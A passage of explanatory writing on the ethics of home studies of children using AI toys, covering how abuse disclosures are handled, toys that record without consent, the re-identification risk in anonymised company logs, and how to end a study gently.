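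A child may also tell the toy something serious. Before the study begins, researchers need to decide who will read the conversations, how soon, and what they will do if a child describes abuse. If nobody reads the conversations until the eight weeks are over, a child could be in danger the whole time. Researchers should also tell families that the research team can't keep such a disclosure secret.

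Researchers can't promise privacy without knowing what the product records. Daily Voice reports that in PIRG's 2026 tests, two toys listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on, and a robotic pet photographed a researcher even in the mode meant to prevent it. In a home, such a toy would also record siblings and visitors who had not agreed to be recorded. Researchers should first test the device in a laboratory and register it under an invented name. They should send it home with a child only if the company agrees to delete the recordings when the study ends.

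Herlin asks AI companies to share anonymised records of real use, because only the companies can see what children ask and when they seem distressed. Such records would be the best check on simulated children. But the children in them never agreed to be in a study, and removing a girl's name does not disguise her if she mentions her school, her street and her father's bakery. It would be safer for researchers to run their analysis on the company's systems and take away only totals. Funding for shared methods is starting to appear. In November 2026, OpenAI committed $2 million to a research network developing tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children, according to its *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*.

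The end of a home study needs as much planning as the start, because a child may take a scheduled ending as rejection, as one boy did with the storytelling robot ELLA. Researchers could tell children at the start when the toy will stop talking, and remind them as the date approaches. They could then let each child keep the toy with its electronics removed.
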